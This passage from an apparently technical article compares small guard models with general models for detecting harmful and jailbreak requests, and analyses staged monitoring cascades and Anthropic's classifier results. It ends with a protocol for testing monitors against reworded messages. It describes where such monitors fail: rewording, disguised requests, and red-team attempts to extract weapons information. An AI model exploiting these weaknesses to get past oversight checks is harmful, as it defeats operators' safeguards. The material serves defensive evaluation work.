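The two ordinary examples made the model worse on five of the six kinds of false claim, three of which the table shows. The altered examples helped with all six but also led the model to reject more claims that were still true, so at least part of the gain may come from the model answering "false" more readily. A monitor whose prompt contains only disguised harmful requests could likewise start flagging requests because they are disguised, even when they are harmless. Pairing each harmful example with a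 harmless request in the same disguise would be safer.

This is indirect evidence about small monitors. Aarnes and Setty tested the altered examples only on this Qwen model and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and many of their edits changed the correct answer, so those edits aren't paraphrases.

### A guard model or a general model

An operator can ask a general model whether a message is harmful instead of using a guard model. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared the two approaches on BELLS, a benchmark of plain and disguised requests. General models with a very simple prompt consistently outperformed the specialised commercial systems. The study concludes that none of the five commercial systems was good enough for high-stakes use and recommends building monitors on strong general models.

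A follow-up supports that conclusion for disguised requests but not for plain ones. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including newer guard models. The table shows the system with the highest detection rate for plain harmful requests and the two whose rates were not significantly different.

| System | Harmful requests detected | False alarms | Time per request |
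|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 seconds |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 seconds |
| Ministral, 3 billion | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 seconds |

On plain requests, the typical specialised system was about five times as fast as the typical general model. A specialised system can also be much cheaper. At the measured prices, screening a million responses would cost about $950 with GPT-5.2 and $86 with Qwen3Guard, or $11 if Qwen3Guard processed them in batches.

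The 0.0% false alarm rate may be too low, because the test had only 300 harmless requests and none were borderline. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 300, and it would raise about 10,000 false alarms in a million such requests. On Young's new prompts, where the harm was usually less obvious, Qwen3Guard caught only about a third of the harmful ones.

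General models did better on jailbreaks than specialised detectors. Their median detection rate was higher on three of four datasets, and their median false alarm rate on harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak was 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for the specialised detectors. One specialised detector, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues conclude that such systems react to the form of an attack instead of its purpose.

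How much these false alarms matter depends on what users send. Few people put a harmless question inside a jailbreak, so an operator might accept these false alarms. But role-play and encoded text also have innocent uses, and a detector that relies on a prompt's format may miss jailbreaks that use a new one.

A small general model doesn't combine the advantages of both designs. The 3-billion-parameter Ministral detected 74.4% of jailbreaks with 29.3% false alarms, and the 14-billion-parameter version detected 68.3% with 9.7%. Newer or larger models within a family mostly raised fewer false alarms but seldom caught more attacks. Two specialised detectors beat all the general models at detecting prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), though the general models were prompted to check for harm, with no mention of injection.

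A small guard is most useful when it checks every request. Suppose an operator receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and can afford to run a large monitor on a random 10%. With 95% recall, the large monitor would catch about 95 of the harmful requests. A small guard that checks all of them would catch 600, even if rewording had cut its recall to 60%. It is also fast enough to block a reply before the user sees it. Because the guard performs best on plainly worded requests, it protects well against careless users who give up after one refusal, but much less well against someone willing to try 50 wordings.

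### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A staged monitor checks every request with a small model and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, better model. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and an 8-billion-parameter model with a low threshold passes on 98% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. A 70-billion-parameter model then receives about 51,000 requests. If it flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones it receives, the two models together catch 931 harmful requests with about 500 false alarms, a precision of 65%. This takes about a sixth of the computation needed to check every request with the larger model. The 1% is optimistic because the harmless requests that reach the larger model are the ones that look suspicious.

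A miss by the small model is final, because the larger model never sees the request. The recall of the whole system is

R = R₁ × R₂,

where R₁ is the share of harmful requests that the small model passes on and R₂ is the share of those that the larger model flags. If rewording cuts R₁ from 98% to 60%, the system misses at least 400 of the 1,000 harmful requests, even with a perfect larger model.

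The small model's threshold for passing requests to the larger model should therefore be low. Passing on more harmless requests uses more computation but blocks few additional users, because the larger model makes the final decision. Passing on only requests with middling scores would be riskier. Pinneri and Louizos found that a guard's scores for equivalent refusals could differ by more than 0.9, so a rewording can turn a confident "unsafe" into a confident "safe", and the request would not be passed on.

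Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on staged monitoring. Its earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for prompts and responses. The system added 23.7% to computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compared an updated version of that system with three new ones. They paid people to find a single method of making the guarded model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

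| System | Computation | High-risk attacks found | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. Together they use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. To save much more, the researchers had to reduce the compute used by the first check.

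The first check was a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total computation to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. Only someone who runs the guarded model can use such a probe, so a company that reaches the model through another developer's service would need a separate small classifier.

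When the probe passes a case on to the classifier, the system averages their scores. These scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which makes averaging more useful. But in a plain cascade, differing errors are a drawback, because two models that each miss a different 5% of harmful requests together miss 10%.

The new system refuses 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% in the first paper, but an updated version of the old system refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is smaller. The 0.05% includes any requests the system was right to refuse, so the false alarm rate is at most 0.05%.

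The saving in computation is clearer than the gain in security. With only one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the probe system's rate extends to about 0.028 per thousand, above the old system's 0.019. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts with automated tools found methods that worked against the two-classifier version on all kinds of target question. These classifiers had special training on synthetic examples, and their sizes aren't public, so a small model with a few-shot prompt may do much worse in the same role.

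### A test protocol

An operator can test a small monitor on reworded messages before relying on it. The steps below assume the monitor labels messages as safe or unsafe.

1. Record the model version, instruction, examples, layout, threshold and the program that reads the label. These make up the monitor, and changing any of them can change its verdicts.

2. Collect labelled messages that fit the policy the monitor has to apply, including harmless messages on sensitive subjects. With 200 harmful messages, a recall of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points. Measuring a false alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.1 points takes some 10,000 harmless messages. Extra wordings of the same message don't replace extra messages.

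3. Reword both the harmful and the harmless messages in several families, such as typing errors, plain paraphrases, changes of style, translations and role-play. Have people check that the correct label still applies. Use more than one source of rewordings, because a monitor may recognise the habits of a related model. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, Ministral's detection fell from 97% to 94% after other models had paraphrased test prompts that a Mistral model had written. Keep some whole families out of the data used to choose the prompt and threshold.

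4. Set the threshold on ordinary harmless messages so that the false alarm rate is, say, 1%, and then leave it alone. Report recall for each held-out family at that threshold, along with the false alarm rate on reworded harmless messages. Otherwise a monitor could seem to cope with rewording simply because it flags more of everything.

5. Count flips by direction, separately for harmful and harmless messages, and state the number of wordings per message. A single flip rate mixes new misses with new false alarms.

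6. Count an unreadable output as a miss if the message was harmful and as a false alarm if it was harmless. Waibl and colleagues leave out replies without a verdict, which makes sense for comparing judgment but can overstate how well a monitor would work in use.

7. Give a person or program a fixed number of attempts to get each of a set of harmful messages past the monitor, and report the success rate with that number.

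8. Repeat the whole test after every change of prompt, even a change of punctuation, and after every change of model. If the operator has chosen the best of several prompts, the final figures should come from messages and rewordings that played no part in the choice.
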